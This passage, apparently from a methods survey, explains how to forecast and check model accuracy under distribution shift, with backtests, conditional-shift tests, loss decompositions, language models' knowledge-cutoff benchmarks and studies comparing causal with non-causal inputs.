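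They also define a stability horizon, the number of years for which a model keeps at least a chosen fraction of a new model's accuracy. With the fraction set at 60%, one model for satellite images had an average horizon of 5.1 years. A second measure, the drift horizon, is the time until the accumulated change in accuracy passes a threshold. It averaged 6.4 years for the same model, and Iovine and colleagues see a common limit of around six years across most of their models. But they followed each model for at most six years and recorded a seven whenever the change did not reach the threshold, which happened for eight of the ten starting years. The six-year limit may therefore reflect the length of the study more than the models themselves. Both measures require labels from the later years, so they can't be used to forecast performance.

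Later data can also be easier to predict. Williams and colleagues left an Australian hospital-admission model unchanged, and its accuracy rose from 81.4% in the training years to an average of 83.0% in 2018–2023. A version that they retrained every six months averaged 85.9%. Comparing the unchanged model only with its original score would miss the gain of almost three points from retraining. Part of that gain may come from more training data, not just newer data.

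Calibration again deteriorated more than discrimination in a study of severe tooth loss. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested an unchanged model from 2016 on an American health survey up to 2024. The AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model was predicting about 27% too many cases. A projection that held P(Y|X) fixed would have kept this ratio near 1 if the model's risks were correct at the start. On a different American survey, the same model predicted too few cases, with a ratio of 1.35, which is a larger error than eight years of change caused within the first survey.

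### Language models and later material

Language models learn facts from text that ends at some date, so their performance on questions about later events can fall abruptly. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. Models had to answer from memory. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on facts from February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The exact month of the drop is uncertain, because resampling the questions gave estimates from July 2024 to April 2025.

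In a second test, models had to give the earnings per share of 50 large American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after the decline was complete. The score of an older model, whose knowledge ended before both periods, fell by about nine points on the same questions, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell 47 points more.

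In forecasting earnings from documents available at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error more than doubled between the two periods, but the older model's error grew by a similar amount. The later quarters were therefore probably harder to forecast, and the study found no clear sign that missing knowledge had made GPT-5.6 Sol worse at forecasting. So the same model can decline steeply on one task and hardly at all on another.

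Whether a test shows a decline over time also depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) made two kinds of question from the same scientific papers. Most models did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions about papers published after their training data ended, but showed no such decline on questions that a language model had written. An evaluator who used only model-written questions could wrongly conclude that the models' knowledge was up to date.

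Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured gradual change by training small language models, each on web text from a single year. They tested every model on text from every other year and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year, to remove differences in difficulty between years. The remaining loss grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year, as is the case for any model in use.

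### Tests of forecasts

Thomas and colleagues also tested forecasts of performance, using 19 versions of openly available language models and 12 datasets with dated examples, such as patents, court decisions and reports of software vulnerabilities. For each year, they predicted a model's score from its scores on material from earlier years.

The simplest forecast assumes that the score will not change. Its error grew steadily as the age of the earlier score increased from one year to eight. Using last year's score instead of the average of all past years reduced the error by about a third. For monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth, and forecasting methods that model the trend reduced the error further. Better forecasts also helped users choose between models. With yearly data, they roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one.

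This does test forecasting, but most of the test material is older than the models, which came out in 2024 and 2025. Three of the datasets end in 2019 or 2020. The results therefore mainly show how scores vary with the age of the material. Performance may change more abruptly on material newer than the training data.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use forecasts of accuracy to decide whether to retrain. They fit a simple regression to the scores of past models, using the training date, the test date, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted. The regression then forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of models not yet trained. They retrain if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost, which combines the cost of future mistakes with the cost of retraining.

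On six of seven datasets, their method had the lowest cost of the ten tested. On electricity prices, its cost was 2.69 when the retraining cost was high, compared with 2.68 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future. The gap was wider when the retraining cost was low, at 2.24 for the method and 1.93 for the schedule. These results measure the quality of the retraining decisions, which can be good even if the predicted accuracies are somewhat wrong. The method treats forecast errors in different periods as independent, so it may understate the uncertainty of the total, as in the hospital example.

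Both approaches extend past scores, which already reflect every kind of change, so neither assumes a stable mechanism. In the hospital where accuracy among older patients is falling, the scores up to year 3 are 86%, 83.25%, 80% and 76.25%. Repeating the latest fall gives a forecast of 72.5% for year 4, close to the true 72%, while the causal projection gives 78%. But this forecast needs labelled patients from every year, so it isn't available before deployment. It can also miss a change that planners know about. Suppose instead that accuracy within each age group is stable, and that a new clinic for older people opens nearby, so their share of the hospital's patients stays at 50% in year 4. Extending the scores of 84%, 82% and 80% would give 78%, but the causal projection would correctly give 80%.

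## Checking the stability assumption on past data

An evaluator who plans to assume that P(Y|X) will stay fixed for the next four years can check whether it stayed fixed in the past, because old records include outcomes. The quickest check is a statistical test that compares past years or sites. A backtest takes more work, because the evaluator repeats the whole prediction from an old date and compares it with what happened. If the two don't match, two further methods help explain why.

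All of these checks need outcome data. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated change lowered a classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors on its 22 inputs gave only sporadic alerts unrelated to the size of the change.

### Testing whether a conditional distribution has changed

To compare two past populations, the evaluator pools their labelled records, marks each record with its origin, Z, and tests whether Z gives further information about Y once X is known. If the prediction assumes label shift, the evaluator swaps X and Y in this test. The second sample can be much smaller than the first, as *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) points out, but it must have labels.

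With two age groups, checking stability only requires counting how often the model was right for each group in each year. Suppose the hospital's model was right for 70% of 200 older patients in one year and 68% of 100 older patients in a later year. Chance could easily produce this difference. But its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 9, so the data are also compatible with the ten-point fall that would ruin the hospital's projection.

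With many inputs, the evaluator needs a model to make the comparison. One method in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) predicts Y from X in the pooled data and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in each population. Another tests whether adding Z as an input improves the predictions. The second method cannot detect a change in the spread of outcomes around an unchanged average. Such a change can greatly increase a model's mean squared error, as in the example of hospital stays.

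In *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, Zhu and Zhao (2026) test whether P(Y|X) is the same in two populations by training two models on the pooled data. Both models take X and a blend of the outcome and random noise, in varying proportions, as inputs. One predicts which population a record comes from, and the other predicts the difference between the outcome and the noise. If P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, the models' errors are unrelated at every value of these inputs. Because the blend gives both models partial information about the outcome, the test can detect changes in the outcome's whole distribution as well as in its average.

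### How often the tests miss a change

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that no such test can work for continuous data without further assumptions. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the true relation between inputs and outcome, will also detect any real change at most 5% of the time. With continuous inputs, no two patients have exactly the same values, so any difference between two samples could come from one very jagged relation that both populations share, with a different risk at a blood pressure of 120.01 than at 120.02. A useful test has to assume that relations like this don't occur, for example by requiring risk to change smoothly.

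Even with reasonable assumptions, the tests often miss small changes. Zhu and Zhao simulated two populations with 2,000 records each and five inputs, and raised the average outcome in one of them by a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise. Four tests detected this change between 7% and 65% of the time, and a change of half a standard deviation between 70% and 100% of the time. The tests can also raise false alarms. In another simulation, with 100 inputs, one of the older tests did so 47% of the time.

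A change in P(Y|X) is harder to detect when the inputs also differ. Lee and colleagues compared how well twelve tests detect a change in the average outcome. At their largest sample size, 2,000, ten of the twelve detected the change at least 93% of the time when the inputs had a narrow range and overlapped well. When the overlap was weak, no test detected it more than 70% of the time. This is a problem because an evaluator relies most on the stability assumption when the inputs have changed a lot.

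The hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If accuracy among older patients has fallen from 70% to 60%, comparing 200 of them from each of two years will detect the fall only about 56% of the time. To raise this to 80%, the hospital needs about 350 from each year.

Testing many years also produces false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, even if nothing has changed. The algorithm in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) compares consecutive years and guards against some of these problems. It first checks whether there are enough records and whether its models fit, and gives no result if either check fails. It can also search for a group of patients in which the relation has changed, then test that group on records not used in the search.

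A confidence interval for the size of the change is more useful than a yes-or-no test. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) shows how to build one for the average distance between two conditional distributions. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the evaluator can see that the sample was too small, whereas a test would show only that no change was detected.

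### A stable past can still end

Suppose the evaluator has plenty of data and finds that P(Y|X) did not change for ten years. If each year has the same independent chance of a change, this record is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change in the next four years would be 70%.

The lung cancer records that Zhou and colleagues studied show why a long history helps. The registries introduced one set of codes for the extent of the tumour in 1983, replaced it with another in 1988, and kept the second set until 2003. An analyst in 2002 who looked back ten years would have seen no change in the codes, but looking back twenty years would have shown that registries sometimes replace them. The analyst could then have asked how the model would perform without those codes.

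The evaluator also has to interpret a test result in light of what people know about the coming years. If the hospital is about to adopt a new treatment, ten stable years under the old one provide little evidence about P(Y|X) under the new one. The evaluator can also check how calibration and discrimination changed in the past, since an unexpected pattern suggests that the wrong mechanism was assumed to be stable.

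### Backtesting the prediction

A backtest checks the estimate the hospital actually wants, which is accuracy some years ahead. It works as follows:

1. Choose a past date and set aside everything that nobody knew at the time.
2. Using only the remaining data, predict how the model of that date will perform in each later year, with an interval.
3. Compare the predictions with the labelled records from those years.
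4. Repeat from other dates.

The first step is easy to get wrong when outcomes take time to arrive. For a model of five-year cancer survival, a backtest from the start of 2005 can't use outcomes for patients diagnosed after 1999. In their study of loans, Rahman and Tabassum trained on loans up to the end of 2009, tested on each year from 2010 to 2018, and used each year's results only to guide what they did in later years.

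Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise from every possible date. They tested models rather than predictions of performance, but their results show why the time order of the data matters. On randomly split data, neural networks had slightly the best AUROC for breast, colon and lung cancer. When the models had to predict later years, logistic regression overtook them after about 30 years for breast cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 4 for lung cancer. A hospital choosing between the two for lung cancer should therefore consider how long it will use the model.

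The hospital can then use the backtest errors to widen its next interval. Suppose it makes six predictions, each for four years ahead, and they turn out to be 6, 1, −3, 5, −1 and 4 points too high. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 3.8 points, but the hospital had expected a standard error of about 2.6 points, as in its current projection for year 4. Replacing 2.6 with 3.8 widens the interval for year 4 from 73–83% to about 70–86%. Six errors are too few to measure the spread well, and the usual statistical correction for this widens the interval further, to 69–87%. Unlike the original interval, both wider ones contain 72%, the true accuracy if the disease mechanism changes among older patients.

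Even the widest of these may be too narrow. If the six starting dates are a year apart, neighbouring predictions share three of their four years, so the errors carry less information than six independent ones. The predictions were two points too high on average, but with so few of them this could easily be chance, so I would not lower the forecast for that reason alone.

A second calculation separates the two main sources of error. Suppose one of the old predictions was 78% and the true accuracy was 72%. The evaluator repeats the prediction with the age mix that actually occurred. If the result is 77%, the wrong forecast of the age mix caused one point of the six-point error. The other five points come from a failure of the stability assumption or from differences that two age groups are too coarse to capture.

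A backtest covers only the kinds of change that occurred during its period. It also underestimates the error if the evaluator tries several methods and keeps the one with the smallest errors. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the method using the earlier dates and measure its errors on the later ones.

### Splitting a fall in performance into three parts

When a prediction has missed, the labels from both periods can show how much of the fall came from a change in P(Y|X). The method of Cai and colleagues compares error rates on a shared population, S, whose inputs have the distribution

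S(x) ∝ P(x) P*(x) / (P(x) + P*(x)).

Write h(x) for the average loss at x in the source and h*(x) for the average loss at x in the target. The rise in expected loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[h] − E_P[h], the effect of moving from the source's inputs to the shared ones, at the old error rates;
2. E_S[h* − h], the effect of the change in P(Y|X), on the shared inputs;
3. E_P*[h*] − E_S[h*], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target's, at the new error rates.

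For the ageing hospital, the second term is the 3.6 points found earlier, and the other two terms add up to the 10.4 points due to ageing. At the old error rates, the model would be wrong for 17.2% of the shared population, compared with 14% of the source, so the first term is 3.2 points and the third is the remaining 7.2.

To estimate the terms, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell source records from target records. With equal numbers of each, a source record's weight is its probability of belonging to the target, and a target record's weight is its probability of belonging to the source. These weights can't become extreme because they never exceed one. A patient aged 90 who could only have come from the target gets a weight of zero and affects only the third term.

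Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment models where they knew what had changed:

| Case | Source to shared inputs | Change in P(Y given X) | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Trained only on people up to 25, used on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25, used on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

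The standard errors are all below 1.3 points. In the first case, people in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. The model did not include education, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. A large second term can therefore mean that an important variable is missing, even if no mechanism has changed.

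In one of the other two cases, the training data contained nobody over 25, so Cai and colleagues collected data on older people, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. In the other, the data included too few older people, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method also explained why domain-adversarial training failed on satellite images. This training makes the internal features of source and target records look alike. It almost removed the first term and reduced the third from 4.6 to 1.5 points, but the second rose from about zero to 5.3 points because the same features now went with different labels in the two populations. Similar-looking inputs are therefore not evidence that P(Y|X) is stable.

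The decomposition works only for measures that are averages of a loss, which excludes the F1 score, and only if the two populations share some kinds of case. Its second term is also an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If accuracy fell by ten points among the hospital's older patients and rose by 5.6 among the younger ones, the term would be zero.

### Finding the group that got worse

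*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called SHIFT. The user first sets the size of the smallest group that matters, for example 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable fall in performance, for example five points.

The first stage tests whether any group of at least that size has had a larger fall because its mix of inputs has changed. It separately tests whether any such group has had a larger fall because P(Y|X) has changed. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and another part to test that group.

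If a test finds such a group, the second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each variable or small set of variables, it tests whether a change involving only those variables could account for the fall across all sufficiently large groups. SHIFT flags the variables if the data do not rule this out. A small sample rules out very little, so a long list may just reflect a lack of data.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts hospital readmission. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but it fell by 15.4 points in a group making up 42% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits stood out as an explanation for both kinds of change, and the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer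 found a significant fall in any group. Someone who saw only the average fall might have blamed the patients or their care and missed the data fault that partly caused it.

In a second case, a model of public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected group and those variables raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.73, though the two confidence intervals overlap.

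SHIFT can easily miss a subgroup in which P(Y|X) has changed. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each population, it detected such a change 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. If SHIFT finds nothing, the evaluator still can't conclude that P(Y|X) stayed the same in every subgroup.

### Using the visible change to gauge the hidden one

If past checks show that P(Y|X) changes, the evaluator needs to estimate roughly how much it will change next time, before any outcomes arrive. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, found that the change in the inputs can help with this estimate. They studied treatment effects, not the accuracy of predictive models, so applying their results to accuracy is an extrapolation.

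The data came from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, the researchers used the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the other. They then predicted the result at the second site and compared it with the real one, as in a backtest, but across places instead of years.

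After adjusting for the participants' characteristics, the 95% intervals still contained the real result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals calculated without accounting for any differences between sites. The adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the truth, and the intervals did not include the remaining uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues then measured both kinds of change on a common scale. For the inputs, they divided the difference in each input's average by that input's standard deviation, then took the root mean square of the results. For the conditional shift, they took the part of the difference in effect that the inputs did not explain and divided it by the standard deviation of the unexplained part in the source. On this scale, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the shift in the inputs. Without the standardisation, the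 pattern disappeared or the resulting intervals became much wider.

This gives a simple interval:

adjusted estimate ± (standardised input shift) × (standard deviation of the unexplained part).

Jin and colleagues' interval reached 95% coverage for most of the hypotheses and was much narrower than worst-case intervals. When results from other experiments at the same sites were available, they set its width from the past ratios of conditional shift to input shift. A hospital could set the width from its backtests in the same way, so that the interval is wider in years when the patients have changed more.

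They explain this with a model of random shift. In the model, the population consists of many small groups of equal size, defined by both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. Between one site and the next, each group becomes a little more or less common, independently of the others. These changes affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree, so researchers can use the shift in the recorded ones to estimate the likely size of the shift in the unrecorded ones. Treatment effects have an extra advantage because researchers assign the treatment at random at every site, so that part of the variation does not shift.

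A model's accuracy lacks this advantage, so under the random-shift model with many unrelated inputs, the ratio of conditional shift to input shift would follow a standard normal distribution. An interval that assumes a ratio of at most one would contain the true value only about 68% of the time, and the evaluator would need to make it about twice as wide to reach 95%.

Suppose the hospital's inputs shift by a tenth of a standard deviation. For age, that means the older share rises from 20% to 24%. Predicted accuracy is then 85.2%. The unexplained part of the 0–1 loss has a standard deviation of 34 points, so the simple interval is ±3.4 points and the doubled one is nearly ±7. A rise in the older share to 60% would shift age by a full standard deviation. If age were the only input, even the simple interval would then be ±34 points around 78%, which is too wide to be useful.

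The random-shift model does not suit that second case anyway. Jin and colleagues restrict their findings to settings where researchers try to keep conditions the same and the differences arise from many small accidents. They warn against using the model when recruitment changes deliberately, such as when one study enrols university students and the next only middle-aged people. A hospital that opens a clinic for older patients, or a bank that starts lending to a new kind of customer, is also changing its population deliberately. Age or income may then change a lot while the conditional shift is small, or the recorded inputs may change modestly while something nobody recorded changes a lot.

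## How often the assumption fails, and whether causal inputs help

A hospital can use backtests to check how stable P(Y|X) has been in its own records. To study its stability elsewhere, researchers have trained models in one place or year, tested them on labelled data from many others, and measured what caused each loss of accuracy. In tabular data, large losses between places usually come from a change in P(Y|X). The largest test so far found no sign that models using only the causes of the outcome perform better in a new place, although a well-known argument says they should.

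### Natural shifts in five datasets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used three outcomes from an American census survey, along with data on traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on one state, city or year and tested it on others. For each pair of source and target, they then used the decomposition of Cai and colleagues to calculate the share of the fall in accuracy due to changes in P(Y|X). A share above one half means that the fall comes mainly from conditional shift.

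Their main analysis covered 169 pairs. Of those that lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy, 87% suffered mainly from conditional shift. The introduction instead gives the share as 80% of 169 pairs with large losses, and Namkoong repeats that figure in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. But the appendix shows that the 169 pairs include those with small losses. The smallest number of large-loss pairs that fits the percentages in the appendix is 47, of which 41 suffered mainly from conditional shift. If that is the right number, about a quarter of the 169 pairs had a large loss caused mainly by conditional shift.

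The full benchmark has more sources. Adding up its counts for pairs that lost more than five points gives this picture:

| Outcome | Inputs | Pairs | Mainly conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, between states | 9 | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Public health insurance, between states | 18 | 115 | 104 (90%) |
| Change of address, between states | 21 | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Severe traffic accident, between states | 47 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
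| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, between cities | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Public health insurance, between years | 18 | 4 | 0 |

The table leaves out accidents with California as the source, because the paper lists 31 such pairs although there were only 13 target states.

Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shift is common because tables leave out important inputs. In the comparisons between states, the share of conditional shift falls as the number of inputs rises, which fits this idea, but four outcomes are too few to establish a pattern. A test on one pair gives more direct support. A model of income trained in California lost about ten points in Puerto Rico, mostly through conditional shift. The relation between the inputs and income had changed most for people with a college education in jobs such as management and teaching. These jobs require good communication, and most people in Puerto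 Rico speak Spanish. Adding English proficiency as an input reduced the loss to about two points, but it made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

The comparisons between years matter most for someone who plans to keep a model in one place. In those comparisons, changes in the inputs caused most of the loss in performance, which is mildly encouraging. But the evidence comes from four pairs with one outcome, in New York and California, and EuroSCORE's record in heart surgery shows that P(Y|X) can change a great deal within one country.

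The percentages also depend on which datasets the researchers chose. None of the five is medical, and pairs with the same source share a model, so their results are not independent evidence. In older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on one group did almost as well on a second group as one trained on that second group. In a revised version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024), conditional shift is still the most common kind.

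### How wrong an estimate would be

Reweighting the source errors can predict only the part of a loss that comes from the change in inputs. In the decomposition, conditional shift accounts for 89% of the 10.3-point loss from California to Puerto Rico. Reweighting would therefore have predicted a loss of roughly one point and overestimated accuracy by about nine. For any pair that lost more than eight points mainly through conditional shift, it would overestimate accuracy by more than four points.

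These figures are approximate because the decomposition measures the change in P(Y|X) on a shared population, while the evaluator's error depends on the target's own inputs. In the ageing hospital, the decomposition gives 3.6 points but the evaluator's error is 6 points, because older patients are more common in the target than in the shared population.

The studies also provide little evidence about pairs with small losses. A reweighted estimate can be wrong for these pairs too, because a change in the inputs may raise accuracy while a change in P(Y|X) lowers it.

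### When source accuracy stops being a guide

Even if the level of accuracy is hard to predict, the model with the best source score may still do best in the target. Liu and colleagues tested this with 22 training methods, each in 200 configurations. For seven source-target pairs, they used R² to measure how well a straight-line fit predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. An R² of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means the line doesn't help.

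| Source and target | Loss of accuracy | Part due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 13.0 points | 0.04 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 6.8 | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 10.2 | 0.38 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0.51 |
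| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair by changing the age mix within one state. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the two pairs where changes in the inputs caused most of the loss, and much less well in the other five. However, the fit does not get steadily worse as conditional shift grows. The taxi data have the largest share of conditional shift but a middling R².

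A poor fit can lead to the wrong choice of model. In Mississippi, a random forest predicted changes of address with 80.2% accuracy and logistic regression with 76.9%. In Hawaii, the random forest fell to 72.0%, while logistic regression stayed at 76.9% on average.

Accuracy before and after the data change is usually much more closely related for images than for tables. Accuracy fell sharply on a newly collected test set for ImageNet, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to missing information, since a census record, unlike a photograph, leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Methods that estimate accuracy on new data by assuming a straight-line relation with accuracy on old data therefore have weaker support for tables than for images.

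### The case for causal inputs

If P(Y|X) changes so often, it might help to restrict X to the causes of the outcome. The main theoretical argument for this concerns the worst case. It assumes that the data include all the direct causes of Y, that the mechanism for Y is the same everywhere, and that populations differ only through changes to the inputs, which can be of any size. Write θ for the coefficients of a model f_θ, and let Q range over all the populations that such changes can produce. The coefficients of the causal mechanism are then

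θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))].

No other choice of coefficients has a lower expected loss in its own worst population. This is a minimax result, because the coefficients minimise the maximum expected loss.

A small example shows what the guarantee is worth. Suppose that the severity of a disease, Y, equals a recorded cause A plus random noise with variance 1, and that a laboratory reading Z equals Y plus separate noise with variance 1. A model that predicts Y from A alone has a mean squared error of 1 in every population. The best model with both inputs predicts the average of A and Z, which halves the error to 0.5. Now suppose that a new laboratory's readings are all d units higher. The error of the model with both inputs rises to

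0.5 + d²/4.

At d = 1, the model that uses both inputs has an error of 0.75, which is still lower than the causal model's. The causal model has the lower error only when d is above 1.41. At d = 4, the other model's error is 4.5. Using both inputs therefore makes sense if the expected changes are moderate, but a model that must be safe against any change should use only A.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to give a similar guarantee without a causal graph, using data from at least two source populations. It searches for a way to summarise the inputs so that one classifier, applied to the summary, is the best possible in every source population. Among such summaries, it favours those with a low total loss. In the earlier example of coloured digits, colour predicts the label better in one source than in the other, so IRM should learn to ignore it. Liu and colleagues note that IRM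 can fail when relations are nonlinear, and that what it learns depends heavily on how the data are divided into populations.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether causal inputs help on real data. Fourteen of their 16 tasks came from a collection introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). The outcomes included income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. In the income task, models trained on other parts of the United States were tested on New England. In the unemployment task, models were tested on people without a high-school diploma.

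Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by consulting published research and a doctor. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider "arguably causal" set also contains inputs that may affect the outcome, or that affect it and are affected by it. An anti-causal input is almost certainly an effect of the outcome.

For diabetes, the four causal inputs were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also leads people to change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. For death in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 inputs counted as causal, and another 1,445 counted as arguably causal.

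For each set of inputs, they trained tree-based models, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to resist distribution shift. They tuned each method on source data and selected models by source accuracy, as someone without target labels would have to do. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both source and target, or were within statistical error of it. The models with arguably causal inputs came next, and those with only causal inputs came last. The fall in accuracy from source to target was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. Causal inputs did better on this measure only for death in hospital, where the fall was small because the model gave nearly every patient the same prediction. The difference in the fall between all inputs and the arguably causal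 ones was within the margin of error in 15 tasks.

Using all inputs gave a much larger advantage in the income task than in the diabetes task. Depending on the inputs used, target accuracy ranged from about 60% to 80% for income, but only from about 82.5% to 83.5% for diabetes and about 95% to 96% for unemployment. Using all inputs was also best when Nastl and Hardt measured balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

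Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better than a constant prediction in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks. This fits the earlier example of three classifiers, where the most useful input was an effect of the outcome because the mechanism producing it was stable.

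Methods that search for stable relations automatically did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough source populations, neither IRM nor any of four related methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none. One identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the causation almost certainly runs the other way.

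Nastl and Hardt also removed causal inputs one at a time and tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task, in case they had sorted some inputs wrongly. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether students in an online learning program answer a question correctly. Some models for that task did better in new schools without the input that records which skill the question tests. That input is one of the clearest causes in the study, and nobody has explained the result.

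### Whether the test was fair to the theory

According to the minimax argument, causal inputs give the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes. But each of the 16 tasks measures accuracy in only one target, and most real changes may be too mild for the guarantee to matter. Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that causal inputs had the best target accuracy only after a strong shift. They accept the theorem but question whether its assumptions are realistic.

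One of those assumptions is that the data contain all the direct causes, and the strict causal sets clearly don't. In the hypertension task, people in the source are not overweight, while people in the target are overweight or obese. Obesity raises the risk of hypertension, but it was classed as only arguably causal, so the causal set left it out. People with the same age, sex, race, smoking history and diabetes status should therefore have a higher risk in the target. This changes P(Y | causal inputs) even if the disease mechanism stays the same.

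The arguably causal inputs are a fairer test because they come closer to including every cause. With them, accuracy fell about as much as it did with all inputs, and it was no higher. So even this comparison gives no reason to discard the other inputs, though it gives little reason to think that causal inputs are harmful.

A deeper objection is that causal relations may themselves vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. The full mechanism may still be stable if some unrecorded condition, such as the supply of good teachers, explains the difference, but that doesn't help an evaluator whose data lack the condition.

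Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. As candidates, they suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the records system.

### Hidden confounders as an explanation

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of non-causal inputs to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between populations. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Any input related to the policy then carries information about the policy, even if the input has no effect on the outcome. When smoking hasn't been recorded, yellow fingers help predict lung cancer for the same reason.

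Their simulations show that this can happen. In one, the outcome rises with the input within each population, but a hidden confounder makes it fall as the input rises in the pooled data. Ordinary regression and IRM both learned the wrong direction. Adding an input related to the confounder corrected much of the error, and in another simulation the error fell as they added more such inputs.

The theory behind the explanation is less secure. Reddy and colleagues use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Write E for the population a record comes from, φ(X) for the features a model extracts from its inputs, and Ŷ for its prediction. They state that under hidden confounding

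I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

A prediction's information about the outcome therefore equals what the features reveal within each population, minus what the model fails to use. They conclude that a good model has to learn relations specific to each population.

But the equation does not always hold. For example, a hidden factor might make both an input and the outcome common in one population (90% of people have each) and rare in another of equal size (10%), while the two are almost unrelated within each population. The right-hand side is then close to zero, but in the pooled data the input and outcome match for 82% of people, so the input gives about 0.32 bits of information about the outcome.

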